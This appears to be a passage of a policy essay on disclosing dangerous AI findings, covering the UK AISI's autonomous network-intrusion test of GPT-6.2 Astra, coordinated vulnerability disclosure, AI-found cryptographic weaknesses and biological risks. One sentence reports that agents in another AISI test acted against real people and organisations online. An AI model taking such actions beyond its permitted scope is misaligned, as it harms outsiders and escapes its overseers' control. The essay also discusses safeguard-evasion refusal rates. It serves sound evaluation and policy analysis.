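This arrangement largely solves the problem of commercial secrecy, because officials can read trade secrets without passing them to competitors. It does less for public trust, because officials have to keep what they read confidential and the code doesn't require them to publish an attestation. They could publish one saying whether the redactions in a public summary were justified, as METR did in 2025, without revealing the redacted text.

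The United States has no comparable federal law. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents continually. That is more than SB 53 requires or Anthropic's own policy guarantees. The federal government has instead chosen a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Lawfare wrote in October that, under a June 2026 executive order, the framework was to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

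Tech Policy Press (2026) wrote in August that the White House had reportedly finalised the framework but kept it secret. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. There are good reasons to keep some test questions and results secret, especially for nuclear weapons. An attacker seems less likely to benefit from knowing the framework's general terms, such as which companies take part, which dangers the government tests for, and what happens when a model does badly. Without knowing those terms, the public can't tell whether a model has passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or never taken one.

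## Cyberattack capability: measuring and disclosing flaws that can be fixed

The US government has kept its testing framework secret, but on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed account of its hardest hacking test. Two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with no human help.

An AI model can carry out every step of a cyberattack, and if the target is an isolated simulation, a successful attack harms nobody. Testers can therefore observe the outcome they are worried about, which they can't safely do with a biological weapon. Reporting also differs because the owner of a flawed program can often repair it, and once users have installed the repair, a description of the flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

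### The attack on Zero Energy

AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates the computers of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find. The models had to take control of the research part of the network without being told how.

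| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra did this in five hours in its fastest run, which cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five-hour figure in some headlines refers to that run.

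The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78% at the 95% confidence level. But every run was on the same network, Zero Energy, so AISI has a sample of only one for estimating how many well-defended networks the model could beat. Running the model once on each of 12 different networks would be more informative, though at five months per network it would take years of work.

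The test may also exaggerate the gap between the models. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a model that often fails at one of them will rarely finish, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn constant failure into constant success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) of 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is a large improvement, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded in its test with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

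### From the simulation to a real company

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection. A median of 15 hours would give a real team some time to notice an intrusion.

Catching most attacks might still not be enough, because attempts are so cheap. If security teams stopped 95% of attacks like this one, an attacker who tried 20 similar companies would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one, for about $3,400 in model usage. This assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, the first company to catch the attacker might warn the others, or the model's developer might close the account.

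A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold already in place. This affects how well the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

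AISI thinks its result supports the rating, particularly on the second criterion, and that seems right for an attacker who is already partly inside. The evidence that the models could have broken in from outside is much weaker. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Other differences from a real network could have made the test easier or harder. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services and no real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search through. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the security updates dated from before September 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, 2026), so a fully updated network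 might have been harder to break into.

AISI also disconnected the network from the internet, which may have made the models look weaker than they are. The precaution was sensible because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs of another AISI test in July.

The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the public versions, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, so 91.5% is not the chance of stopping an attack. But an attack that runs for 15 hours gives OpenAI's monitoring many chances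 to detect it.

These safeguards protect people only while attackers have no equally capable model to download. In July, AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones at hacking. If that gap held, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that the figure does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

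### How much people would gain

No people took part in AISI's test, so it did not measure uplift as a trial would, but it is still informative about people who can't hack. If a novice would almost never get into Zero Energy with the internet alone, but could obtain the model without safeguards, set it up and leave it to work, the uplift would be close to 100 percentage points. Expert hackers might get in anyway, in which case the model would hardly raise their success rate and would mainly save them time and money.

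Some researchers expect roughly the reverse in biology, where trained people may benefit first because someone has to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory, whereas in hacking the model can carry it out itself.

But the hard part for a novice may be obtaining and setting up an unrestricted model, and only a trial with people would show how hard that is. Participants might also make the model less effective, as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study often seemed to do.

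Controlled trials seem to be much rarer for hacking than for biology, and recent models have made the early evidence obsolete. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial with 62 volunteers from within Meta, half experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

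Everyone used the model second, so Meta could not separate the model's effect from that of practice or tiredness. Groups of 31 were also too small to rule out a useful gain. Even without these flaws, the trial would reveal little about models that can finish an attack alone, because people in 2024 mostly asked a chatbot for advice.

A modern trial could use a simulated network like Zero Energy. Researchers would randomly assign novices and experts to work with only the internet, with the best downloadable model or with a new model, and would also run the new model alone. Computers would record who got in, how long it took and whether a human security team noticed, so experts would not need to grade plans. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 if the median was typical. Most of the money would go to building the network and paying the participants and defenders.

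### What AISI published

AISI's blog post and technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), name the models and give the success rates, times, costs, starting conditions and main defences. AISI also acknowledged its setup error and described the models' work in general terms, as forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

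An attacker could learn from this that the two Astra models are worth having, but AISI added little to that risk because OpenAI had announced the "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. OpenAI also controls access to both models and tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it.

The publication gave defenders more to act on than a similar report on biology would. Almost every organisation runs a network and can install updates or hire someone to watch for intruders, whereas a hospital or shop could do very little about a dangerous biological result. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

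It would be different if AISI's report explained exactly how the models got into Zero Energy. The network is invented, but it runs on Windows, which real companies use. If a technique discovered there would also work on real networks, the software's maker should hear about it before the public does.

### Telling the owner first

Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw confirms that it is real and tells the program's owner privately. The owner then releases an update that fixes the flaw. After that, the owner or the finder announces the flaw, sometimes keeping the technical details private while users install the update.

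Finders usually set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish the flaw even if the owner has done nothing. Without a deadline, an owner could save money by leaving the flaw in place, and users would never know they were at risk.

AI developers already work this way. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity?*, a post by the security company MindFort, says that the model found two previously unknown flaws during tests before its release and that OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. The post comes from a vendor, so it deserves some caution. AISI's case was simpler because it used several AI models to look for faults in its own computing platform and had no outside owner to persuade. The models found a flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it before publishing an account.

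The wait is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker discovers it independently, the risk over a three-month wait is about 6%. If attackers get AI models that raise the monthly chance to 10%, the three-month risk rises to about 27%. Long delays therefore become more dangerous when attackers can use the same models that find flaws for defenders.

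### More reports than repairs

Coordinated disclosure also depends on owners having enough time to repair flaws, and AI is making that harder. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives totals of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded repair. The share eventually fixed will probably be higher, because some repairs may not have been recorded and maintainers had little time to act on the newest reports.

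To clear the other 4,866 within 90 days, maintainers would have to fix an average of 54 a day. Microsoft can evidently repair flaws on that scale, but much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers. If Anthropic enforced a deadline anyway, it could publish thousands of unfixed flaws, but extending the deadline indefinitely would give attackers more time to find them. Anthropic could reduce the problem by reporting the most serious flaws first and sending a tested fix with each, although a maintainer would still have to check it.

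According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws that researchers find, and that share has changed little during the surge. At that rate, they would exploit about 68 of the 4,866 flaws. Nobody knows in advance which 68, so maintainers can't safely ignore any of them.

The number of exploited flaws can also grow while the percentage stays the same. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, while the 2025 total of under 50,000 would include fewer than 700. These figures cover only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers have had less time to use the most recent flaws.

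Evidence from actual attacks has changed quickly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers were using AI to exploit familiar ones faster and more cheaply, often with downloadable models.

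For now, organisations seem to be in more danger from old flaws they haven't fixed than from the kind of original research the Astra models did. Publishing a fix protects only those who install it. It can even help attackers for a while, because it reveals that anyone who hasn't updated is still exposed.

### Cryptography, where a repair can take years

In 2026, AI models also began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages private and prove who sent them. A weakness in a widely used method affects the users of every product that relies on it, not just those of one program. Experts have to agree on a replacement, companies have to build it into their products, and some old devices may never receive it. Even after the method is replaced, an attacker might be able to read encrypted messages recorded years earlier.

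The first findings were fairly easy to publish because they didn't affect systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

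HAWK was still a candidate in a US standards process, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* explains, so almost nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is moving to new methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

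By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had findings they were not prepared to publish. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about the weaknesses they had found.

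The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The reported request was to keep existing findings secret and halt most of the search for new ones. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the leading cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

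The best argument for a pause is that each new weakness could leak before anyone has a replacement ready. AI companies have lost control of dangerous things before, and a leaked cryptographic weakness could do damage for years.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger if other groups are close to finding the same weakness. Suppose a rival would find it within a year, but replacing the method would take five years. A pause would then protect people for at most a year and might delay the start of the replacement. The small team could avoid that delay by passing its findings to the people designing new standards. The NSA might not encourage this, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness that others haven't repaired is useful for interception.

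Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies are right that there is no immediate threat. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone with the code can see whether it works. An attack that is only somewhat faster than earlier ones is harder to assess. A computer can check a mathematical proof of the improvement, but experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right claim.

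For some complete attacks, a company could prove that the attack works without revealing how. An outsider could create a new signature key, keep the secret part private, and challenge the company to forge a signature. A valid forgery would show that the company could break the signature scheme. This kind of test can't show that a weakness is harmless, which is what the companies are claiming here. A few independent cryptographers would need to read the findings and attest to that.

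News of the request is a small attention hazard because it gives capable attackers reason to think there are weaknesses worth using AI to find, though it doesn't reveal which methods have them.

### Which biological findings someone can repair

Biological findings, and findings about AI models that help with biology, range from faults that a company can fix in days to dangers that nobody can remove.

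| Finding | Who could repair it | How long a repair might take |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model refuses too few dangerous requests | Its developer | Days or weeks |
| DNA-screening software misses some harmful orders | Software makers and the companies that use it | Months |
| A pathogen resists existing treatments | Drug and vaccine developers | Often years |
| A downloadable model helps people make a weapon | Nobody, for existing copies | No repair |
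| A method makes a pathogen more dangerous | Nobody | No repair |

Among faults in AI models, those in hosted models are the most like ordinary software flaws. SecureBio found weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed them before SecureBio described them publicly. The researchers who found gaps in DNA-screening software also told the affected companies first.

A pathogen that resists treatment is more like a weakness in cryptography. It may be possible to develop a new drug or vaccine, but it has to pass trials and reach millions of people. It makes sense to tell vaccine developers early and to withhold the details that would help someone make the pathogen. A fixed publication date makes less sense, because the work could easily take longer than expected.

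Coordinated disclosure offers little for the last two findings in the table. A developer can decline to release its next model, and governments can restrict materials or improve their monitoring for outbreaks, but these measures only reduce the danger and don't remove what people already have. A disclosure deadline is meant to put pressure on an owner who can make a repair. Where there is no such owner, it only sets the date on which attackers get the information, so a deadline would be harmful for the most sensitive details.
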